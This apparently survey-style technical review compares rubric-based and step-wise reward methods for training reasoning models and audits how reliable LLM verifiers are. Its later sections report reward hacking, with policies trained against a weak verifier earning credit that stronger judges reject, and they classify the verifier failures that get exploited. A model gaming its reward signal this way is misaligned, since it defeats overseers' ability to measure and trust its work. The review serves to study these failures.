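The baselines include two outcome-only algorithms, GRPO, from DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath*, and DAPO, a later variant whose settings Xie and colleagues adopted. GRPO-VPS scores each step by how much it raises the policy's own probability of the right answer. The other two baselines, RaR (from Gunjal and colleagues) and RGR-GRPO, give each response one rubric-based score. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced RGR-GRPO in *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* for questions in several sciences. Its rubrics contain criteria for facts and for the logic of the reasoning, but a response that meets every factual criterion gets full marks even if its logic fails.

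The figures below are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.40 | 54.63 |
| GRPO | 58.54 | 61.65 |
| GRPO-VPS | 61.68 | 61.40 |
| RGR-GRPO | 63.24 | 67.73 |
| DAPO | 67.26 | 72.31 |
| RaR | 68.96 | 73.06 |
| Step-wise rubric reward | 72.53 | 75.81 |

The step-wise reward beats RaR by 3.57 points at the smaller size and 2.75 at the larger. RaR beats DAPO by only 1.70 and 0.75 points, so most of the advantage over training on outcomes came with the step-wise reward. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, and some of these differences could change in a repeat.

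Xie and colleagues attribute the gains to the length of the solutions. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the improvement over RaR on each benchmark correlated closely with the average number of steps (r = 0.91). AIME 2025, with an average of 3.6 steps, gained 5.83 points, while Minerva Math, with 1.6, gained nothing. But the larger policy gained only 0.83 points on AIME 2025 and 6.62 on Minerva. It gained less than a point on every benchmark except Minerva and OlympiadBench. The correlation was calculated from six benchmarks at one model size, and the results at the other size don't support it.

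Changes to the method for the 8-billion-parameter policy give a better idea of which parts matter.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.53 |
| Outcome and rubric merged into one reward before the trainer assigns it to steps | 72.06 |
| SUGGEST criteria only | 71.39 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B as verifier | 70.86 |
| RaR | 68.96 |
| No normalisation of step scores | 56.76 |

The version in the second row uses one combined reward, as RaR does, but gives it only to the steps that received rubric scores. It beats RaR by 3.1 points, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from which steps receive the reward. Normalising the two terms separately added only 0.47 points, and the combined reward did better on three of the six benchmarks. Using a different verifier lowered the score by 1.67 points, almost half of the method's lead over RaR.

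Requiring numbered steps had little effect by itself. DAPO averaged 67.26 with the step format and 67.85 without it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea separately in medicine. Clinicians helped design 26 criteria. An automatic procedure then merged criteria whose verdicts were strongly correlated, removed those that nearly every solution met or failed, and rewrote those that rarely applied, which left 15. Average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks was as follows.

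| Policy | Outcome reward only | With one rubric score per rollout | With a rubric score per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.0 | 41.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5 | 56.8 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, after imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 46.0 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, after imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4 | 57.1 | 59.5 |

Scoring each step beat scoring the whole rollout in every row, by 2.4 to 6.3 points. One score per rollout was barely better than an outcome reward, and worse when the policy had first imitated DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Zhang and colleagues multiply the rubric term by 0.05, while Xie and colleagues give it full weight, so the advantage of scoring steps doesn't seem to depend on weighting the rubric heavily. But a turn in a search for medical evidence is a more natural unit than a numbered heading in a proof, and the policies were small.

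### Faithful reasoning

Xie and colleagues took one solution to each AIME 2025 problem from three versions of the smaller model to see whether the reasoning improved along with the answers. They define the faithful reasoning rate as the share of solutions with a right answer and no step judged wrong.

| Solutions | Untrained | RaR | Step-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all steps correct | 4 | 10 | 14 |
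| Right answer, some step wrong | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, all steps correct | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Wrong answer, some step wrong | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Faithful reasoning rate | 13.3% | 34.5% | 46.7% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between 34.5% and 46.7% is 10 solutions compared with 14, which could easily be due to chance. A single solution per problem is a noisy measure, and the untrained model got 4 problems right here although its average over 32 attempts corresponds to 7. The percentages also use slightly different totals (29 solutions for RaR and 30 for the other two), and a few solutions fall into none of the four categories.

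Half of the increase comes from right answers, which rose from 12 to 14, and half from two solutions in which RaR's policy reached the right answer with a faulty step. Xie and colleagues say their policy was the only one with no such solutions, but the untrained model had none either. In the 1,000 solutions to training problems, half of those with right answers contained a wrong step, so repeating the test on problems like these would be far more informative.

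If every step is valid and the solution is complete, its answer should be right, so the wrong answers with no wrong steps need explaining. The judge may have missed an error, or the program that extracts the final answer may have misread it. A solution may also have only correct steps but be incomplete, because it overlooks a case or hits the length limit before giving an answer. Xie and colleagues don't say which of these happened.

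Judge error would matter most, because the same judge certified all 14 of the step-wise policy's right answers. Its prompt included the reference answer, which could make it more lenient towards steps that lead to that answer, as with the judges that Taşaltı and colleagues tested. In a problem about seating people in a row of chairs, the judge accepted every step of the step-wise policy's solution, including the second, which concluded that "our calculation of 2907 should be correct" and gave the right remainder, 907.

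### Self-correction and looping

Xie and colleagues also argue that RaR teaches a policy to revise its work endlessly, because a rubric score for the whole response rewards visible effort. They tested this with 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem. A solution counted as looping if it contained more than 20 self-correction phrases, restarted at step 1, repeated a step heading, or if more than 10% of its paragraphs were duplicates.

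| Measure | Untrained | RaR | Step-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction phrases per solution | 0.9 | 25.4 | 14.8 |
| Solutions that loop | 56.8% | 48.1% | 26.5% |
| Accuracy when looping | 25.9% | 24.2% | 42.5% |
| Accuracy otherwise | 16.1% | 53.4% | 52.8% |

By this definition, RaR reduced looping compared with the untrained model, but the form of looping changed. The untrained model averaged 0.9 self-correction phrases per solution, so at most about 4% of its solutions can have contained more than 20, and nearly all its looping must have been repeated headings or paragraphs. Self-correction rose sharply under RaR, to 25.4 phrases per solution, but it also rose to 14.8 under the step-wise reward. Outcome training may also cause much of the increase, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to interrupt itself without any rubric, but there is no figure for a policy trained on outcomes alone.

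On these problems, the two trained policies were about equally accurate when their solutions did not loop. The step-wise policy did better overall because it looped less often and reached the right answer more often when it did loop. Some of its advantage may come from finishing more solutions within the length limit rather than from reasoning better at each step. On the hardest fifth of OlympiadBench, it beat RaR by 13.4 points, and its responses averaged 3,645 tokens compared with RaR's 5,933.

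The figures for RaR warrant some caution because they imply an overall accuracy of 39.4%, while the main results give 43.2% on the same benchmark with the same number of attempts.

The step-wise policy can finish a solution without solving the problem. One AIME question asks for the smallest possible sum of the distances from a point to the five corners of a pentagon. RaR's policy kept restarting its coordinate calculations and never gave an answer. The step-wise policy wrote that the minimum "might be" 20√3 plus other terms, then answered 58, when the right answer was 60. Xie and colleagues present this as a benefit of the step-wise reward because the solution kept its structure and ended with a definite answer, although the policy had guessed that answer.

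## Experiment: a model that writes its own criteria

In Xie and colleagues' work, GPT-5 wrote every criterion before training began, so the rubrics could not change as the policy improved. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, had the policy write new criteria throughout training and rewarded it for writing useful ones. Their method, RLCER, grades the reasoning trace, including its false starts. In one example, the policy interrupts itself with "Wait" several times before settling what the question means.

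### One model in two roles

The policy solves problems under one prompt and writes criteria under another, using the same weights. Each training step treats a problem as follows:

1. The policy produces eight rollouts.
2. For each rollout, the policy reads the problem and the trace and writes a rubric. The prompt asks for 5 to 15 criteria, each worth 1 to 5 points, or −1 to −5 if it describes a flaw.
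3. A verifier with frozen weights returns true or false for every criterion on every trace.
4. A filter keeps the criteria whose verdicts vary between rollouts and correlate with right answers.
5. The remaining criteria from all eight rubrics determine each trace's rubric reward.

One problem points out that 2013 consists of four consecutive digits (0, 1, 2 and 3, in some order) and asks how many later years before 10000 also do. The policy answered 131 instead of 149. After reading this trace, it wrote five criteria, shortened here:

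| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the digit sets, the rule on leading zeros and the range of years before counting | +3 |
| Lays out each digit set clearly, for example in bullet points | +3 |
| Avoids recounting by first identifying the sets that lie wholly above 2013 | +3 |
| Fails to check edge cases | −4 |
| Lists small sets by hand instead of applying a formula | −2 |

The rubric reward rescales the points to between 0 and 1:

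rubric reward = (points earned − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

If all five criteria pass the filter, the possible totals run from −6 to 9. A trace that avoids recounting but lists small sets by hand earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, so its rubric reward is 7/15, or 0.47.

The policy's total reward for a rollout is the rubric reward plus 1 for a right answer or minus 1 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore gets at most 0 and a right answer at least 1, so the criteria can only affect the ranking among rollouts with the same result.

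For writing a rubric, the policy receives

writer's reward = (criteria that pass the filter / criteria written) + (1 if the format is right)

If two of five criteria pass, the reward is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The prompt also requires that the trace the policy has just read score below the midpoint on the rubric. Sheng and colleagues added this rule because a stronger model, given a question and a reference answer, had listed only merits that the reference answer already had.

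The policy writes each rubric after reading a different trace, so comparing the eight rubrics with one another would be unfair. Sheng and colleagues therefore used PPO, an algorithm in which a second network predicts the reward and the advantage depends on how far the actual reward differs from that prediction.

### The correlation filter

A criterion passes if its verdicts are not all the same and their correlation with answer correctness is above 0.2. Suppose four of the eight rollouts have right answers, and the verdicts on one criterion are as follows:

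| | Criterion met | Criterion not met |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 2 | 2 |

For true-or-false data, the correlation is the difference between the products of the two diagonals, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

(3 × 2 − 1 × 2) / √(4 × 4 × 5 × 3) = 4 / 15.5 = 0.26

The criterion barely passes. If one fewer right rollout had met it, the correlation would be zero. With four right answers among eight, 0.26 is the smallest positive correlation possible, so any positive correlation is enough to pass.

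A useless criterion can therefore pass easily by chance. Suppose its verdicts are coin flips that have nothing to do with the reasoning or the answer. Counting the possible outcomes gives these probabilities:

| Right answers among eight rollouts | Chance that a coin-flip criterion passes |
|---|---|
| 1 or 7 | 47% |
| 2 or 6 | 30% |
| 3 or 5 | 32% |
| 4 | 36% |

A criterion that nearly every rollout meets is less likely to pass. If each rollout meets it with probability 0.9, whether or not its answer is right, the criterion passes 24% of the time when four rollouts are right.

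The filter selects criteria that right answers meet more often than wrong ones, so even criteria that pass by luck favour right answers. Suppose the eight rubrics contain 80 equally weighted criteria, four rollouts are right, and each rollout has an independent 50% chance of meeting each criterion. About 29 criteria would pass. Right rollouts would meet 69% of these on average and wrong rollouts 31%, so the rubric reward would separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly without measuring anything about the reasoning.

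The published formula also treats penalties like other criteria, even though the verifier returns "true" for a penalty when the flaw is present. Applied literally, the filter would keep a penalty only if the flaw were more common in correct rollouts than in incorrect ones. The training code presumably reverses the sign for penalties.

### Training without an outcome reward

To test whether the criteria provide a useful signal on their own, Sheng and colleagues removed the outcome term and trained the policy on the rubric reward alone. Accuracy on AMC 2023 and AIME 2025 rose steadily. When they replaced the rubric reward with random numbers between 0 and 1, accuracy did not improve, and it dropped suddenly around step 200. They conclude that the policy's own criteria give reliable guidance even without outcome rewards.

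The comparison with random rewards shows that an arbitrary reward would not have worked. But the filter used the stored answers to choose the criteria, so information about correctness reached the policy. The coin-flip calculation suggests that even meaningless criteria could have produced some improvement. The random rewards don't test this possibility because they did not go through the filter. A better control would replace the verifier's verdicts with random ones and then apply the same filter.

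### Accuracy

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base first to imitate a stronger model, then for 1,500 steps on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of 17,000 mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy over 16 responses per question. Sheng and colleagues took 100 questions in each of three fields from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge.

| Benchmark | 4B, outcome reward | 4B, with criteria | 8B, outcome reward | 8B, with criteria |
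|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 29.38 | 29.38 | 34.79 | 37.50 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.21 | 30.63 | 32.50 | 33.33 |
| AMC 2023 | 79.53 | 81.88 | 84.53 | 86.41 |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.16 | 44.91 | 46.56 | 48.77 |
| SuperGPQA, engineering | 39.75 | 40.19 | 42.94 | 45.00 |
| SuperGPQA, medicine | 28.50 | 31.63 | 38.31 | 36.50 |
| SuperGPQA, science | 42.88 | 41.81 | 48.81 | 50.25 |

The criteria raised the average by 0.9 points for the smaller policy and 1.3 for the larger, though each policy did worse on one benchmark. The larger policy got 13 more answers right out of 480 on AIME 2024 and 4 more on AIME 2025. The results don't include the variation between training runs, and differences this small could change if the training were repeated. The gains on GPQA Diamond are still encouraging because the policies trained only on mathematics.

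All seven benchmarks score final answers. These results don't show whether the reasoning became sounder, which Yuan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues did check.

Sheng and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B the generated criteria as hints in its prompt. Accuracy improved, and on AIME the chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right improved even more. The criteria evidently contained some useful advice, but the policy writes them after reading an attempt at the problem, so part of the benefit could come from information about that attempt.

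The method also needs more computation than outcome training for the same number of steps. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports that each problem with eight rollouts requires eight extra rubrics and 64 verifier calls.

### Saturation during training

Sheng and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter policy whose criteria earned it a reward only for their format, not for the share that passed the filter. The rubric reward for its reasoning rose during training, which means that its traces met the criteria more easily as training went on. The filter had already removed the fully saturated criteria, so the rise came from criteria that still distinguished between some rollouts. This is direct evidence that criteria distinguish less between rollouts as a policy improves, even when the policy writes new ones for every problem.

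With the reward for passing criteria, the rubric reward instead fell over time. The average correlation between verdicts and right answers rose, while it stayed flat in the other run. Accuracy on the three mathematics competitions was steadier and eventually higher than in the other run. Both versions beat outcome training, so some of the benefit did not depend on the writer's reward.

The writer is rewarded for correlation, so the higher correlation shows mainly that the training worked, though Sheng and colleagues interpret it as a sign of more informative criteria. *SkillCoach* (2026), which revises rubrics for how AI agents use their tools and skills, checks its criteria more independently. It compares them with a human-written account of the key steps and ignores whether the agent succeeded. Coverage of those steps rose from 71.6 to 83.7 after revision.

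When Li and colleagues reran RLCER as a baseline for their own method, the share of criteria with 40 characters or fewer rose from 15.3% to 28.1% during training. Criteria this short are usually bare labels, such as "Flow and Coherence", which leave the verifier to interpret what they require. The rerun therefore did not show the criteria becoming more precise. This is consistent with the rising correlation, because a bare label can still predict right answers.

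The RLCER policy trained by Li and colleagues averaged 66.7% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a policy trained on criteria from an untrained Qwen3-8B. RLCER was at a disadvantage because its policy was trained only on mathematics, for 500 steps and with a 1.7-billion-parameter verifier, while the other policy was trained on many kinds of task. RLCER had the highest score on the MATH benchmark, by 0.1 points, but did much worse on logic puzzles. No run used only an outcome reward, so no other group has tested the main claim. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also includes RLCER as a baseline, but its RLCER scores match those of Li and colleagues on all eight benchmarks, which suggests that the paper reused them.

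### Weaknesses in the design

The filter compares each criterion only with the answers, not with the other criteria, so it removes saturated criteria but not paraphrases. The writer's reward may even encourage paraphrases. Suppose the policy writes five criteria and only one passes the filter, a share of 0.2. If it replaces the other four with paraphrases of the one that passed, and all five get the same verdicts, the share rises to 1. That one requirement then counts five times in the rubric reward. The policy is prompted to write criteria from several categories, which may limit this, but the eight rubrics for a problem are still likely to overlap.

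When a group's rollouts are all right or all wrong, the correlation is undefined and no criterion can pass. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time gets all eight rollouts right in 43% of groups, and at 95% this rises to 66%. The outcome reward gives no signal in those groups either, so criteria could be especially useful there.

The filter can also favour unsound reasoning that leads to right answers. Suppose three of the eight rollouts cancel the sixes and get 1/4, one divides correctly and gets 1/4, and four try to divide by a common factor but make an arithmetic error. The criterion "cancels only common factors" is true of one right rollout and all four wrong ones, so its correlation with correctness is −0.77 and the filter rejects it. "Strikes out the repeated digit" has a correlation of +0.77 and passes. The same could happen with miracle steps if the policy recalls the answer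 more reliably than it derives it.

These examples are extreme, and sound reasoning usually leads to right answers more often. Even then, a criterion can pass because it detects a symptom of failure rather than a cause. Training cut responses off at 12,288 tokens, so "reaches a clear conclusion" would pass whenever some rollouts hit that limit. A policy may also repeat itself when it is failing to solve a problem, which would make "avoids redundant recounting" predict right answers even if recounting does no harm. Rewarding that criterion could teach the policy to check its work less.

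In the problem about years with consecutive digits, the policy left out 18 years beginning with 3 or 4 from the two lowest digit sets. None of the five criteria covers this omission. Sheng and colleagues say that the penalty for listing small sets by hand identifies the key problem in the trace, but a careful solver could list those sets by hand and get the correct answer, 149.

### The case for supervision without human labels

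Despite these weaknesses, RLCER has the advantage of needing no human judgements of reasoning, whereas step scores like those of Lightman and colleagues depend on a large number of human labels. Its filter uses stored answers, which outcome training already requires. The policy also writes new criteria from its current traces, so the criteria can change as its reasoning does.

Sheng and colleagues did rely on a stronger model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking. It supplied 20,000 examples of mathematical reasoning and 20,000 of criterion writing for the policy to imitate, as well as the verdicts used to train the verifier, a version of Qwen3-4B-Base. The outcome-only policy started from the same imitation stage, so those 40,000 examples don't explain its lower accuracy. But only RLCER used the verifier during reinforcement learning, so some of its advantage may come from Doubao's verdicts.

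Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method also works only on problems whose answers a program can check, because it relies on stored answers. Li and colleagues avoid stored answers by rewarding the model that writes the criteria when those criteria lead a small verifier to rank the policy's recent responses above its older ones. In mathematics, their model learned to put the expected answer into the rubric. For a problem about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, it gave 80% of the weight to whether the answer was an area of 144.

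This makes a weak verifier more reliable, but it means grading the answer again instead of the reasoning. RLCER creates a similar incentive, because a criterion that names the right answer would have a correlation close to 1 with answer correctness. In Li and colleagues' run of RLCER, only 4.5% of criteria contained a specific value such as a number or formula, so the policy does not seem to have exploited this.

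### Renewing criteria for responses

Other methods update their criteria during training without correct answers to correlate them with. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy to search for sources and write long research reports. The verifier graded the reports, not the reasoning behind them. *EvoRubric* (2026) contrasts RLCER with *DR Tulu*, in which a separate model that is not itself trained writes the criteria.

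Each question starts with a set of permanent criteria that a model writes after searching the web. At every training step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's current reports and search results, then adds criteria for useful new information or for bad behaviour, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. The trainer drops any added criterion that gives every report the same score, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked. This removes saturated criteria, but like other methods that favour variance, it can keep vague ones that the verifier scores inconsistently.

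Renewing the criteria improved average scores by up to 2 points over the permanent criteria alone, and the difference grew during training. Both versions beat random rewards. Shao and colleagues also replaced the GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built the policy from, as criterion writer and verifier. Qwen3-8B wrote new criteria using only the finished reports, not the search results behind them. After 1,000 steps, the average was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. A model of the policy's own size can therefore supply useful criteria and verdicts for reports.

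*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts with human-written criteria and adds to them by comparing pairs of responses, one from the current policy and one from an earlier version. OpenAI's o3-mini identifies differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover and turns them into criteria. After eight comparisons, a further step that RLCER lacks merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria per prompt.

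The experiment compared training Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on the renewed rubrics with training it on the human-written criteria alone. With the policy from the previous step as the comparison, the renewed rubrics raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 36.2% to 38.1%. Criteria based on one response at a time gave 33.6%, which suggests that comparing responses helps a model find useful criteria. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, the win rate rose from 46.4% to 55.0%, but only from 28.0% to 30.4% after correcting for response length, so much of the apparent gain came from longer responses.

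## Audits of the verifier

The rubric reward depends on the verifier's verdicts, whoever writes the criteria. A verifier normally receives the problem, the text to grade and one or more criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a typical prompt that lists every criterion for a response in one call and requires an explanation for each, followed by true or false. The response must satisfy every part of a criterion, except that examples after "such as" or "including" are optional. If a criterion describes a flaw, "true" means that the flaw is present. Other researchers make different choices on most of these points, and several have measured the effect on accuracy.

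### What the verifier reads

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests whether models judge answers better when they also see the reasoning. On one set of factual questions, 23.2% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% of the answers when it saw them alone and 88.0% when it also saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer answers when it saw the reasoning, down from 43.0% to 18.8%. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but it also rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%.

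Every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more wrong answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 had written the reasoning. Inserting true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning made nearly all the judges more likely to reject the answer, so the verdicts depended partly on how smoothly the text read. The judges in this experiment had no rubric, but a verifier that grades reasoning also has to read it, so a weak one may be just as easy to sway.

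### One criterion or the whole list

Checking criteria one at a time takes more compute, because the verifier has to reread the text for each one. But when it checks them together, its verdict on one criterion can depend on the others in the list, an effect that *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference. When Qwen3-32B graded medical responses, 88.7% of its verdicts were the same whether it saw one criterion or the whole list. But responses had up to ten criteria each, and only 36% of responses got the same verdict on every criterion. Random variation explains little of this, since verdicts matched at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the same call. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but a reward that changes with the order of the list is unreliable.

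*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives the halo effect as another reason to judge each criterion in a separate call. This effect, known from human grading, occurs when an impression of one quality affects the judgement of others. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) also found in *RubricEval* that separate calls were more accurate when models checked whether responses followed instructions.

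Grading several criteria in one call seems to do more harm as the text gets longer. Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical responses with the criteria together and separately, and agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 points. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found small and mixed effects on research reports averaging 7,100 tokens. On records of coding agents averaging 49,400 tokens, every model they tested got worse once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. The tasks also differ in other ways, but a verifier searching a long text for several things at once has more chances to miss one.

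### Verdicts, explanations and votes

Peng and colleagues chose yes-or-no verdicts because people can label them reproducibly, while a graded scale needs its own definitions and more subjective judgement. But a scale can convey more, as the 0-to-10 scores did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment. According to *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), detailed instructions make a judge's scores more consistent when the prompt is reworded, and the choice of scale affects how reliably the scores distinguish better texts from worse ones.

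Asking the verifier to explain before it gives a verdict lets it work through the evidence first. Pan and colleagues found that this improved accuracy, and that combining it with separate calls increased agreement between different verifiers. Chen and colleagues describe a stricter system, RULERS, in which the verifier must cite evidence from the text for every decision.

Telling the verifier to be strict is less dependable. Peng and colleagues added an instruction to count a criterion as met only if it was explicitly and completely satisfied. On the coding records, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These figures come from a fifth of the data, with only about 29 unmet criteria among the coding records, so a few verdicts could account for much of the change.

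Majority voting over repeated calls also helped, and most of the gain came within three to five votes. Combining different models might help more, because they tend to make different mistakes. The sets of criteria that three leading models misjudged overlapped by only 16% to 21% on average.

### Large prompted verifiers and small trained ones

A prompted model is the simplest verifier because it needs no training data, but small models are often inaccurate. Pan and colleagues scored models by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing gives 50%. On easy cases, Qwen2.5-7B scored 65% and Qwen3-235B scored 90%. On hard cases, GPT-4o scored 56% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%. Pan and colleagues chose the hard cases because strong models disagreed about them, so these scores are a poor guide to everyday accuracy. The reference verdicts for those cases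 came from o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which makes o3's leading score of 85% hard to interpret.

Training can make a small verifier more reliable. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) used reasoning models to check the steps of mathematical solutions. Changing a few words in the prompt shifted F1 by up to 3 or 4 points, and many outputs contained no usable verdict. Light training on examples of verification mostly fixed these problems. Yuan and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter scorer to be more reliable, although such a scorer also learns its teacher model's mistakes.

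### Accuracy on longer texts

Comparing Peng and colleagues' two kinds of text gives a rough idea of how length affects accuracy. The table shows balanced accuracy against human labels, with one criterion per call. The last row gives the average for the human annotators before they settled their disagreements.

| Verifier | Research reports (7,100 tokens) | Coding records (49,400 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
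| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The smaller models lost 12 to 17 points, while GPT-5.4 lost only 2. The coding records differ in more than length, since they also require knowledge of tools and project rules. But they contain failed attempts, backtracking and repairs, so they resemble hidden reasoning traces more closely than a finished report does.

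*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li et al., 2025) tested models on 1,236 reasoning traces, averaging 4,418 tokens, in which annotators had marked the faulty sections. Prompted models were worse at finding errors in traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than in traces of 1,000 to 3,000. Process reward models were steadier across lengths but worse overall. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached an F1 of 40.8%. All the models are now old, so the trend with length is more informative than the score. DeepSeek-R1 also did 36% worse at finding errors in its own traces than in those of other models, which is a reason not to let a policy verify itself.

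Part of the decline occurs because longer traces give the verifier more statements to get wrong. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) had small models label each statement in a logical argument as true or false. The share of correct labels barely changed as the arguments grew longer, but the chance of labelling a whole argument correctly fell. If a verifier judges each statement correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every statement right in 60% of ten-statement traces and 0.6% of hundred-statement traces. A criterion like "every step is valid" therefore becomes less reliable with length even if the verifier's accuracy on each step stays the same.

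Dividing the text reduces how much a verifier must read at once. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) rewrites a proof as separate modules and checks each one. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) checks step by step and re-examines every suspected error before rejecting a proof. In a test on 21 research-level proofs, the method still failed to verify three valid ones. Both methods suit finished proofs better than traces full of abandoned attempts.

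### Training against a weak and a strong verifier

None of these tests uses texts optimised to score well with the verifier. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI published an audit that tracked verifiers over the course of training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 scientific prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they trained one policy against a weak verifier and another against a strong one, with otherwise identical settings.

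A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores were not used in training, re-scored the responses on the same rubrics. Any gap between the panel's scores and the training reward therefore comes from how the graders applied the rubrics.

Mahmoud and colleagues chose the training verifiers by comparing several models' judgments with the panel's majority vote on responses from the untrained policy.

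| Verifier | Agreement, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong credit, medicine | Wrong credit, science | Missed credit, medicine | Missed credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 92.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 | 90.8 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 | 75.8 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 | 67.5 | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

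They chose GPT-4o-mini as the weak verifier and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. GPT-4o-mini is a realistic choice because it is cheap and because Gunjal and colleagues had used it as their verifier.

The error columns are shares of all verdicts, so the three figures for each subject add up to 100. These shares understate the chance that a verifier credits an unmet criterion, which is the rate that matters for how much verifier noise weakens the reward. If 30% of the criteria were met, roughly the level of the panel's scores for the untrained policy, then GPT-4o-mini credited 15% of the unmet criteria in medicine (10.3/70) and 28% in science (19.8/70).

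### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts on 300 test prompts per subject every 25 training steps. A criterion is newly credited if the training verifier marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the checkpoint before. The credit counts as wrong only if all three panel models reject it. The exploitation rate is

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

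Suppose the training verifier newly credits four criteria, with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. All three panel models accept the first and reject the second and third. They disagree about the fourth, so it doesn't count as wrong. The exploitation rate is (3 + 1)/10, or 40%.

| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

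By the end of training against the weak verifier, the panel rejected most of the newly credited rubric weight. In medicine, the rate also rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so exploitation is not limited to small policies.

The error rate among new credits can be high even if the policy hasn't learned to mislead the verifier. Responses would vary between checkpoints even if the policy stopped changing, and some of the verifier's errors would count as new credits. Once real improvement stops, those errors make up a larger share of the new credits.

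The rewards are better evidence of a loss from training. Reward under GPT-4o-mini kept rising, but the panel's score in medicine rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. Scores on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the verifier, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was 0.316 at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, but the gap between training reward and panel score appeared in both subjects.

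### Three kinds of wrong credit

To find out why the verifiers gave wrong credit, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from the four runs. For each case, they gave GPT-5.4 the criterion and the explanations from both sides, and it described the failure in one sentence without mentioning the subject matter. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. The examples below show each kind of failure on the problem of simplifying 16/64.

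| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Credits "divides by a common factor and checks the result" when there is no check |
| Treating implicit content as explicit | 34.6% | Credits "states that 16 divides both numbers" when the solution only writes 16/64 = 1/4 |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Credits "explains why only common factors cancel" because the solution mentions cancelling |

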